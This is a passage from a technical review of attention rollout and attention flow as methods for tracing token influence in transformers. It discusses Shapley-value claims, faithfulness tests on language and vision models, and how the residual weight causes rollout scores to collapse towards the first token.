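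Biccari and colleagues treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads information. They warn against interpreting its scores as causal effects, because rollout omits the value and output matrices, normalisation and MLPs. The same warning applies to attention flow.

Averaging also hides the role of individual heads. To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema use its own attention matrix at its layer and head-averaged matrices at every layer below, since its input can include the output of any earlier head. Metzger and colleagues sometimes follow a single head number through all the layers instead, reasoning that heads tend to perform the same task from layer to layer. This is hard to justify because the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering the heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so nothing in the architecture links head 3 in one layer to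 head 3 in the next.

### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that flow has theoretical guarantees that raw attention and rollout lack. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a payoff among the players who produced it together. Let v(S) be the payoff for a group S. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which that player raises the payoff on joining, averaged over all n! orders in which the players could join:

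φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over the orders, and P is the group already present when player i joins. The formula gives the only division of the full payoff that satisfies three fairness conditions: a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players who always change it equally get equal shares, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of their shares in each.

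Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat nodes in one layer, such as the input tokens, as the players, and define a group's payoff as the total flow through its members. They compute the flow once, on the whole network, so blocking a token removes exactly the flow that went through it, regardless of which other tokens are in the group. Each token's flow is therefore its Shapley value. The argument fails for players in different layers, because blocking one would change the flow through another.

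They rule out rollout by extending their proof for raw attention weights, which always add up to 1. If a token is removed, the other weights increase to keep the total at 1, so the token contributes nothing to the total even though its own weight is positive. In the example, M and R would still total 1 without K, yet rollout gives K a score of 0.18.

This comparison treats the two methods differently, because it redistributes attention after a removal for rollout but does not recompute the flow for attention flow. If rollout is also computed only once, and a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, then every rollout score is a Shapley value. The same definition makes any list of numbers Shapley values, so the fact that flow scores are Shapley values is not by itself a reason to prefer flow.

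Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. Recomputing the maximum flow for each group of tokens in the example shows the effect. K alone can receive 0.40 and M alone 0.70, but together they can receive only 0.70, because both use the edge from R to position M. K therefore adds 0.40 if it joins before M and nothing if it joins after. Averaging over all six orders gives Shapley values of 0.20 for K, 0.375 for M and 0.425 for R. These differ from the flow scores and put R ahead of M again.

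Their own solution is to compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value by construction, and they acknowledge that the result is trivial.

Another objection, from Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, is that the flow to all tokens at once is usually not unique. In the example, R can always send out a total of 1, but K's share can be anything from 0 to 0.40, depending on how M divides what it receives. They built the graph in two equivalent ways for a range of input lengths and depths, and the two versions never gave the same optimal flow. Abnar and Zuidema's scores avoid this problem because they come from calculating the maximum flow for each token separately, and that maximum is a single number even though several patterns of flow may reach it.

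This undermines one of the uses that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose. They suggest that if a token has zero flow at one layer but not at the layer below, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer. But K can have zero flow in a valid joint solution even though a path with a capacity of 0.40 leads to it. And even if no path exists, replacing the token could change where later heads attend.

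The payoff is also far from what people want to explain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. With a single readout position, however, the total flow to all tokens is always 1, so it cannot even reflect confidence. The fairness conditions guarantee a fair division of attention flow, but that division may have little to do with influence on the output.

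### Flow in language models

Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow to models that generate text. Because a decoder uses a causal mask, edges lead only from a position to itself and to later ones, and all flow must end at the position that predicts the next token. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, they also connect the encoder's final vectors to every decoder layer.

Metzger and colleagues require a correction that makes scores independent of position, so that if every edge had the same capacity c, every token should get a score of c. Without a correction, the flow from token m to the prediction of token n would be c(n − m) in a network with at least two layers, because n − m useful edges leave token m. This gives early tokens an advantage, as Abnar and Zuidema expected. Dividing by n − m would remove it. But their printed divisor, 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the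 number of tokens, simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every token m and so cannot correct a difference between tokens.

The error affects how to interpret their finding that, whatever the input, the first token gets the most flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from very short conversations. Part of the pattern could come from the uncorrected advantage of early tokens, and part from the strong attention that language models commonly give the first token.

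They also applied flow to RoBERTa, an encoder they used to classify sentiment. Adding a smiling emoji to "John is a good killer" raised the probability of a positive label from under 1% to 59%. The flow scores for the new sentence still ranked "killer" as the most important ordinary word and gave the emoji little weight, although all the flow in some individual heads went to it. Averaging the heads may have hidden the emoji's effect on the prediction.

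*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses flow to decide which tokens in a language model's reasoning should receive credit during reinforcement learning. Its method, FlowTracer, sends flow forward from the question to the answer. Much of the attention in this direction leads to filler, formatting marks or hypotheses that the model later drops. FlowTracer therefore reweights the edges so that all the flow entering a token continues towards the answer, which resembles a random walk restricted to routes that end there. It then scores each token by the flow passing through it. Because these scores come from attention, a high score does not establish that removing the token would change the answer.

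### Gradients as capacities

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also change what the capacities measure. Their method, Generalized Attention Flow, has three versions. The first uses the head-averaged attention weights, the second uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to each weight, and the third multiplies each weight by its gradient before averaging. None of the three includes the identity matrix that Abnar and Zuidema add for residual connections, so even the first version differs from the original method.

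The gradient version can give capacity to a connection with zero attention. For a single head, the derivative of the output with respect to K's weight is K's value vector, which need not be small when the weight is zero. This capacity measures what would happen if the head attended to K slightly more, even though the connection carried nothing in the actual run. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight makes the capacity zero. Both gradient versions also set negative values to zero, so they omit attention that lowers the predicted class's score, even though removing that attention could change the output.

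To make the joint flow unique, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty called a log barrier, which grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. With flow fₑ and capacity uₑ on edge e, the penalty is

−μ Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the problem has only one solution, and a small μ keeps that solution's total flow close to the maximum. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the proof again relies on computing the flow once for the whole network, so it offers no more assurance than the earlier results.

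They tested the method on BERT classifiers for five datasets by masking the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens and averaging the drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop means the method found tokens the model relied on more. On IMDB film reviews, the drop was 0.498 with attention weights multiplied by their gradients, 0.491 with gradients alone and 0.313 with attention weights alone. The best competing method reached 0.371. All three versions use the same flow calculation, so the improvement over attention weights alone must come from including gradients in the capacities.

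The other datasets showed much smaller gains. Weights times gradients beat the best competitor by 0.022 on SST2 and by 0.005 on both Amazon reviews and AG News, but lost to it by 0.014 on Yelp. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp loss to slang and typing errors in the reviews, but did not test that explanation.

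## How well rollout and flow match measured influence

To test a trace, researchers compute its scores for one input, estimate each token's influence on the same input by ablation or gradients, and compare the two. They then average the results of these comparisons over many inputs. This test is stricter than averaging the scores and influences at each position first and comparing the averages, because a method can do well on that comparison just by favouring early or late tokens by the right amount.

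### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema ran the first test of this kind on their six-layer verb-agreement classifier, which has eight heads per layer and is 96% accurate. For 2,000 sentences, they ranked the tokens by their scores at the CLS position and again by their blank-out effects. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They did the same with gradients.

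| Compared with | Scores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
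| | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow both match blank-out far better than raw attention does. In the middle layers, raw attention has almost no relation to influence. Flow matches blank-out as well as rollout does and matches gradients somewhat better, so Abnar and Zuidema consider it more reliable. But results vary a lot between sentences. At the last layer, the standard deviation of the blank-out correlation is 0.24 for rollout and 0.39 for raw attention.

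In this model, raw attention at layer 1, where each position still holds only its own token, ranks the tokens almost as accurately as rollout through all six layers. It scores 0.69 against rollout's 0.71 on blank-out and 0.53 against 0.54 on gradients.

Rollout's score at layer 1 is oddly low. Mixing in the identity matrix raises CLS's weight on itself but leaves the other tokens in the same order, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. A drop of this size is plausible, since moving the lowest-ranked token to the top in a 15-token input reduces a perfect correlation to 0.625.

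The part of CLS's score that comes from staying in place halves with each layer, to 1/64 after six layers. Some of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from CLS falling back down the ranking rather than from better tracing of the words.

### Weak results on a pretrained model

Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 sentences from the SST-2 sentiment dataset, comparing the scores only with gradients. At the last layer, the average correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviations are about 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and any advantage for rollout and flow is small.

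No experiment isolates why the two models differ, but the first layer gives a clue. Raw attention at that layer has a correlation of only 0.12 with gradients in DistilBERT, compared with 0.53 in the verb model. Mixing cannot explain the low correlation, because no mixing has happened yet. Either CLS gathers little of what matters at that layer, or its attention weights are a poor measure of how much each token contributes to it. The earlier BERT measurements make the second explanation likely, since heads often put large weights on positions with short value vectors. Rollout and flow use the attention weights from every layer, so they would repeat the error.

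The task probably matters too. Abnar and Zuidema chose verb agreement because it is clear which word should decide the answer. Sentiment can depend on several words and how they combine, as in "not bad at all". The verb model also learned only agreement, while DistilBERT first learned from general text, so many of its heads may have little to do with sentiment.

*Order in the Court* (2021) and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) report another comparison on DistilBERT, measuring how well flow agrees with five other attribution methods on 500 inputs from each of four datasets. Kendall's τ was between 0.02 and 0.24. Two of the five methods are variants of SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values, but flow agreed with them no better than with the rest. Flow was impractical on a fifth dataset, IMDb, because the reviews were too long.

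This is weak evidence against flow, because the other methods also disagree with one another. On the MNLI dataset, LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random deletions, agreed with the other four at 0.12–0.18, similar to flow's agreement with all five (0.12–0.22). *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) notes that Kendall's τ can mislead, because the order of the unimportant tokens adds a lot of noise. Spearman's correlation also uses the whole ranking, so the original test has the same weakness.

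### Language models that generate text

More recent tests usually remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and record what happens to the output. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran two versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- Disruption replaces the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measures the remaining probability of the correct next token. Lower is better.
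- Recovery replaces all the other tokens instead and keeps the top-ranked ones. Higher is better.

The table gives recovery minus disruption, so higher is better. Known 1000 tests factual recall, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and IMDb tests sentiment.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD 2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Last token's attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
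| Last token's attention, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Rollout ranks tokens less accurately than last-layer attention on all three datasets, which reverses the original result. On factual recall, it does worse than a random order. Last-layer attention does better even though it doesn't account for indirect paths. The window and knockout experiments show that these paths can matter, so rollout probably estimates them badly. One possible cause is its bias towards early tokens under a causal mask, which builds up over Llama's 32 layers.

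Lan, Xu and colleagues got a similar result in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), using Llama 3.1 8B on 350 SQuAD questions. They scored each method on how highly it ranked the answer's tokens within the passage, with 1 as a perfect score. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for a random ranking. AttnLRP, which passes credit for the output backward through each layer using rules designed for attention, scored 0.565.

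Lan and colleagues' own method reached 0.601. At each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives an input token from the position generating the answer. It adds a small constant to these weights and multiplies them across layers, so it ignores paths through other input tokens. The test may suit this method, since a model that copies an answer from a passage probably attends to that answer directly. Lan and colleagues also counted only the generation step at which each method did best. They suggest on theoretical grounds that rollout fails in deep models because it adds up many weak paths, which blurs the resulting map.

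An older test supports the same conclusion. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, adapted rollout to generative models by appending the answer to the prompt and collecting attention from the answer's positions. Their own method, AtMan, scales down the attention scores for one token at a time, in every layer, and records how much less likely the answer becomes. They measured the share of each method's total score that fell on tokens people had labelled as relevant.

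On SQuAD, using the language model GPT-J, the share was 23.1% for rollout and 73.7% for AtMan. Rollout did better than an even spread, which would put only about 2% on the short labelled answers. On OpenImages, using the image-and-text model MAGMA, the share was 43.6% for rollout and 65.5% for AtMan. Here rollout did worse than an even spread, because the labelled objects cover 56% of the average image. Deiseroth and colleagues saw very large scores on the last two image patches and suspect that the causal mask caused them. They did not run flow, which they considered too computationally demanding for large language models.

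Human labels mark where the answer is, but a model may also rely on other words. Lan and colleagues therefore also removed tokens and measured how much the generated text changed when they removed the most important ones first instead of last. Rollout scored 0.082 on this test and AtMan 0.055, a difference about as large as the margins of error, although AtMan had ranked the answer's tokens much better (0.315 against rollout's 0.147). Rollout was still far behind the best methods, such as AttnLRP, which scored 0.323.

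*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests rollout on models of gene activity by masking the genes that rollout ranks highest. On models built from Gemma 2 and Pythia, rollout scored 0.017 and −0.002, while a method using AttnLRP's rules scored 1.283 and 0.945 (higher is better). On scGPT, rollout scored higher, at 0.885, but still below the other method's 5.140.

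### Image classifiers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, treats them as tokens and usually classifies from a CLS position. It has no causal mask, so it is closer to the encoders that rollout was designed for.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A good method makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. Their insertion test starts from an all-zero image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a larger area is better. They repeated the tests on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, with a pretrained vision transformer.

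| Method on the vision transformer | Deletion, wafers | Deletion, MVTec |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Final-layer attention from CLS | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random order | 0.480 | not given |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not given |

Rollout did better than final-layer attention on both datasets, which is good evidence that tracing attention through the layers helped in these models. Grad-CAM, a gradient method designed for convolutional networks, did no better than a random order on the wafers. The rollout and final-layer figures for wafers are averages over three training runs, while the other figures come from single runs.

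RISE beats rollout on the deletion test for both datasets. It covers the image with 4,000 random masks and credits each pixel according to the model's confidence when that pixel is visible. The masks set pixels to zero, exactly as the deletion test does, so the test favours RISE. On MVTec's insertion test, rollout did better, scoring 0.855 to RISE's 0.792.

The choice of replacement matters even more. When Jia and colleagues blurred the wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 in the training run they used. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero removes a defect cleanly, while blurring may leave enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of model, method and replacement, so their wafer result is valid but cannot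 be assumed to hold for other combinations.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and got a less favourable result for rollout, which they could apply only to the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Rollout's maps changed least under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity of 0.090 (lower is better). But the maps were also nearly flat, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point.

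Rollout also scored −0.023 on faithfulness correlation. This metric alters random sets of pixels and correlates the total score the method gave each set with the resulting change in output, so higher is better. Every method in the benchmark scored between −0.072 and 0.085. Each trial altered only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and each image had only 20 trials. With 20 trials, correlations between two unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and Nishankar and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.22–0.25 across images. Rollout's near-zero score is therefore not evidence against rollout in particular.

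Rollout scored −0.120 on a related metric, faithfulness estimate, which alters 448 pixels at a time. That was the lowest score of the 13 methods on that model, and it is somewhat stronger evidence against rollout. However, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on one model and −0.093 on another with the same metric, so it may not be a stable measure either.

### Problems with the yardsticks

Tests that remove tokens can disrupt the model by giving it unfamiliar inputs, as blank-out and attention knockout can. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a gentler test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. They find that a method can do well on this test simply by giving every token a high score, because more of the text is kept. To correct for this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen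 so that all methods keep the same expected share of the tokens.

Huang and Chan also distinguish removal tests in which the model recomputes its attention weights on the altered input from tests in which the experimenter holds them at their original values. Rollout and flow assume fixed weights, so holding the weights fixed is the fairer test of how well they trace the content that attention moves. Recomputing the weights also counts a token's effect on where later heads attend, which matters for measuring its full influence, so a trace could do well on one test and badly on the other.

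Gradients may be the least reliable measure of influence. In the Llama test by Jantsch and colleagues, plain gradients ranked tokens no better than a random order on SQuAD and IMDb, so a trace that matched them perfectly would have been no use there. DistilBERT's low correlations could therefore be due to poor gradients as much as poor traces. A blank-out test on the same sentences would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

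Rollout has another limitation that the original test could not reveal. Like flow, it produces one map for each readout position, whichever output one wants to explain. If a language model is choosing between "Paris" and "London", each method gives the prompt tokens the same scores for both words, even if different parts of the prompt support each word. Deiseroth and colleagues partly blame this for rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens.

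The verb task has only two outputs, and their probabilities add up to 1. Blanking out an input token changes both by the same amount in opposite directions, so one ranking of the input tokens can be right for both. A language model chooses the next token from tens of thousands, and one ranking is unlikely to be right for all of them. This is a reason to expect worse results on language models, but it cannot explain the failure on DistilBERT, because the sentiment task also had only two classes.

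## The residual weight and the collapse of rollout with depth

Rollout may do poorly on deep language models partly because Abnar and Zuidema weight attention and the residual connection equally at every layer. Let λ be the share of a layer's output credited to attention, so that the mixed matrix is (1 − λ)I + λA. Rollout sets λ to 0.5, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT less than a fifth of the output comes from other positions.

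### What one half does over 36 layers

The path that takes the residual connection at every one of L layers keeps a token's information at its position and has a weight of (1 − λ)ᴸ. In a 36-layer model, this weight is 0.5³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, when λ = 0.5, and 0.9³⁶, or about 2%, when λ = 0.1. A position can also keep its information by attending to itself, but this helps little. With λ = 0.5 and a self-attention weight of 0.5 at every layer, all the paths that stay at the position have a total weight of only 0.75³⁶, or about 0.00003.

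Attention moves the weight that the residual connection doesn't keep in place, and in a causal model rollout's random walk drifts towards the start of the text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the result exactly for an untrained model, where all the attention scores are close to zero and each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The formula has a separate term, (1 − λ)ᴸ, for the path that stays on the residual connection through all L layers, and this weight goes entirely to the readout position's own token.

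Under even attention, each attention step takes the walk, on average, half of the remaining way to the first position. The average distance from the first position therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ/2 per layer. For a text of 256 tokens and a model with 36 layers, this gives:

| λ | Weight of the path that never leaves | Average number of attention steps | Average position where the walk ends |
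|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0 | 36 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 18 | 1.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 3.6 | 41 |

An average of 1.008 is possible only if the first token gets more than 99% of the score. The other tokens' scores still differ enough to rank them, but with even attention the ranking follows their order in the text, except for the readout position's own token. Attention in a trained model is not even, but a similar drift may help explain rollout's failure on Llama 3.1 8B.

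Attention flow uses the same half-and-half weights, but there the path that never leaves keeps a capacity of at least 0.5 at any depth.

### Why everything drains to the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the collapse is general when a causal model has no residual connections. Their model has one head per layer and no MLPs, and each layer replaces the vectors X with AXW, where A is the attention matrix and W is the value matrix. A token's total weight at a position is then an entry in the product of the attention matrices, which is rollout with λ = 1.

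They assume that the query and key matrices have bounded size, and so do the products of the value matrices. The scores then stay within a fixed range, and a softmax over such scores gives every allowed position at least some minimum weight ε, at every layer. The rest of the proof follows the random walk. From any position at or after token j, the walk has a probability of at least (j − 1)ε of jumping to one of the j − 1 positions before it. The causal mask stops it from ever coming back. The weight on token j after t layers is therefore at most a constant times

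(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

This goes to zero for every token except the first, which ends up with all the weight. So under a causal mask, the common vector that Dong and colleagues' theorem predicts comes from the first token.

However, the theorem guarantees only very slow convergence. If the scores in a row differ by at most M and there are n tokens, the smallest weight could be as low as about 1/(n eᴹ). With 256 tokens and M = 10, that is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound for the second token would take almost four million layers to halve. The theorem therefore gives the limit of rollout, but whether a 36-layer model gets close to it depends on how widely its heads spread their attention.

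Wu and colleagues extend the result to other masks. A sliding window slows the collapse, and a narrower window slows it more, but all the weight still ends up on the first token. If every position can attend to the first K tokens, and those tokens can attend to one another, the weight ends up divided among all K. The proof relies on the minimum weight ε, so it would not apply to sparsemax, which can set attention weights to zero.

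They also consider encodings that favor nearby tokens in each head. ALiBi subtracts m times the distance from each score, so a single layer attends most to the nearest positions. Over t layers, by their approximation, the weight peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. For m = 0.8, each extra layer moves the peak back by about 0.8 positions. A token can therefore become more important with depth even though its weight fades with distance in every layer's heat map.

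This tendency also appears in models' behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight and report its label, using training data that favoured no position. Deeper networks were consistently more accurate when the match came earlier, whichever position encoding they used. But large language models do not respond only to their first token, so a theory that predicts complete collapse must be incomplete.

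### Measuring λ instead of assuming it

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that it leaves out the actual strength of the residual connection. They keep rollout's product of matrices but give each layer t its own weight:

Rₜ = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜAₜ

To measure λₜ, they compare the lengths of three vectors: the residual stream x entering the layer, the attention output a, and their sum. The calculation treats x and a as two players in a game whose payoff is the length of the sum, and gives attention its Shapley value as a fraction of the payoff:

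λₜ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

Suppose x has length 10 and a has length 2. If they point in the same direction, their sum has length 12 and λ is 0.17. If they are at right angles, λ is 0.11. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has length 8 and λ is 0, because a shortens the residual stream. A simpler formula, ‖a‖ / (‖x‖ + ‖a‖), gives 0.17 in all three cases.

The measurement uses only a forward pass, so it does not capture influence. It produces one number per layer for the whole input, using vector lengths computed over all positions together. Positions with very long vectors can therefore dominate the result, and it hides the large differences between positions that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT.

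### Three drifts

Herasimchyk and colleagues then ask how the parts of a causal model push rollout scores towards the start or end of the text. They assume that for any cutoff k, an earlier position gives at least as much of its attention to the first k tokens as a later position does. Their averaged attention matrices almost satisfy this assumption. It fails in at most one comparison in a million for their ALiBi models and in 0.42% of comparisons for models with RoPE, an encoding that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

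Under this assumption, they prove that the causal mask produces a drift towards early tokens, in that adding a layer never reduces the total score of the first k tokens. Lowering any λₜ strengthens the residual connection and shifts the score towards recent tokens, since more of it stays near the readout position. Position encodings that favour recent tokens also push the score in that direction.

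In the models Herasimchyk and colleagues studied, the opposing drifts often give a U-shaped profile, with high scores at both ends and low scores in the middle. This resembles language models' known tendency to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. But the drifts do not guarantee a U shape. The researchers construct a three-token example that satisfies the assumption and gives the middle token 84% of the score. They leave open whether the profile explains failures to retrieve information, since they measured influence and not task performance.

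### When collapse happens with residual connections

The main theorem says that collapse at infinite depth depends on the sum of the λ's:

- If λ₁ + λ₂ + … is finite, each position's own token keeps a positive share of that position's rollout row, so the scores cannot all go to the first token.
- If the sum is infinite, the first token's share goes to 1 at every position.

The theorem assumes bounded query and key matrices, as in Wu and colleagues' work, and a bound on how much position encodings can change the scores within a row. To limit amplification by the value matrices, it also assumes that the sum of λₜ × max(0, Cₜ − 1) over all layers is finite, where Cₜ is the most that layer t's value matrix can stretch a vector. These conditions again keep every allowed attention weight above some ε.

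A residual connection is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. Any constant λ above zero has an infinite sum over layers, so lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 only delays the collapse. A shrinking λ may not prevent it either. If every layer added an attention output of the same length and direction as the original embedding, the residual stream would keep growing and λₜ would fall as 1/(t + 1), but the sum would still be infinite. With λₜ = 1/t², the sum is about 1.64, so the collapse never completes.

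No real model has infinitely many layers, so the theorem cannot be used to tell whether a particular model's rollout has collapsed. Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish a finite sum for the λ's they measured. For an actual model, the size of the sum matters more. Over 36 layers, the sum is 18 if λ is 0.5 at every layer and 3.6 if λ is 0.1.

### The test on ten language models

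Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three versions of rollout, with λ set to 1, set to 0.5, or measured at each layer. They used ten language models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on texts from three collections, giving 30 combinations of model and collection. For each combination, they averaged the gradient influence of each of 256 token positions over many texts, then scaled the averages to add up to 1.

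They then calculated how far, on average, the rollout scores would have to move along the text to match the measured profile. A distance of 1 is the full length of the text. The single-model rows below use FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Layers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM-176B | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
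| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Mean of all 30 settings | | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

A distance of 0.60 is about 153 positions and 0.09 is about 23. The measured λ gave the closest profile in all 30 settings. The half-and-half rule did barely better than no residual connection, and in the deepest models the two are equal to two decimal places, as one would expect if both have collapsed.

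Gradients are a doubtful measure of influence, so the researchers repeated the comparison with blank-out on the same ten models. The mean distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The gradient and blank-out profiles differed from each other by 0.06, so the rollout with measured λ, at 0.10, has little room to improve.

The formula for λ matters, though. With the simpler formula, which ignores direction, the mean distance on FineWeb-Edu rose from 0.10 to 0.24. This formula did worse for every RoPE model but better for three of the five ALiBi models. It gives a higher λ whenever the residual stream is longer than the attention output and the two are not aligned, so small overestimates may be enough to cause a partial collapse.

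How badly the half-and-half rule fails also depends on the length of the text. With 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, the rule was 0.15 to 0.20 away from the measured profile for the three ALiBi models of about 7 billion parameters, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 for the measured λ. This is likely because ALiBi keeps each attention step short, so the walk needs more layers to reach the start of a longer text. For the RoPE models, the half-and-half rule was still 0.55 to 0.74 away.

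In another experiment, the researchers multiplied every attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions were in the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence that λ affects real influence than a match between two curves. But the predicted changes were often far too large. In MPT-7B, weakening attention was predicted to raise the last 26 positions' share of influence by 8.9 percentage points, but raised it by 1.6.

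### Position profiles and single inputs

All these results concern the average influence of a position over many texts, so they do not show that rollout with a measured λ can find the influential tokens in one text. For the ALiBi models, the attention scores included only the mask and the preference for nearby tokens, not the content. The attention matrices are therefore identical for every text of a given length, and "key" and "the" would get the same score in the same position. For the RoPE models, the matrices were averages of real attention, adjusted for the value and output matrices, so they also contain nothing specific to one text.

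An average profile is also easier to match than it may seem. A flat profile would be 0.5 away from one that puts everything on the first token. If the measured profiles are about 0.62 away from that first-token profile, a flat profile could be as close to them as 0.12, though it would be further away if they are U-shaped. The test compares three versions of rollout but does not include a flat profile as a baseline. Falcon's distance of 0.03 is clearly smaller than a flat profile could achieve, but MPT-7B's 0.15 may not be.

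In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) tested the half-and-half rule one input at a time, on BERT-base models trained for sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). They measured the residual share at each position and layer, using vector lengths as Kobayashi and colleagues did but including the layer's second normalisation. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the rollout scores at CLS and estimates made by multiplying each gradient by the embedding.

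| Rollout of attention weights | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual connection | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Half and half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Measured share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Assuming a residual weight of one half was no better than ignoring the residual connection, and on SST-2 it was worse. Using the measured weight improved rollout on all three datasets. BERT has no causal mask, so drift to the first token cannot explain this, and the wrong residual weight must distort rollout in other ways too. But a correlation of 0.19 is weak. When Modarressi and colleagues replaced the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that attention moves, even the version that assumed one half reached 0.48 on SST-2, and measuring the residual connection raised it to 0.73. Correcting λ therefore improves rollout but leaves much of its error.

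### When every position gets the same scores

Without a causal mask, a deep rollout can still collapse, but onto a common set of scores instead of the first token. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which compares the rows of the rollout matrix:

κ = ½ maxᵢₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

κ is half the total difference, added over all tokens, between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 if two positions draw on entirely different tokens and 0 if all positions have the same scores. Biccari and colleagues show that the total difference between any row and the average row is less than 2κ, so every row is close to the average when κ is small.

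Rola gives an extreme case with two positions that attend only to each other. Their attention rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so κ is 1. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix turns both rows into (½, ½), and κ falls to 0 in one layer. With λ = 0.1, the rows would be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and κ would be 0.8.

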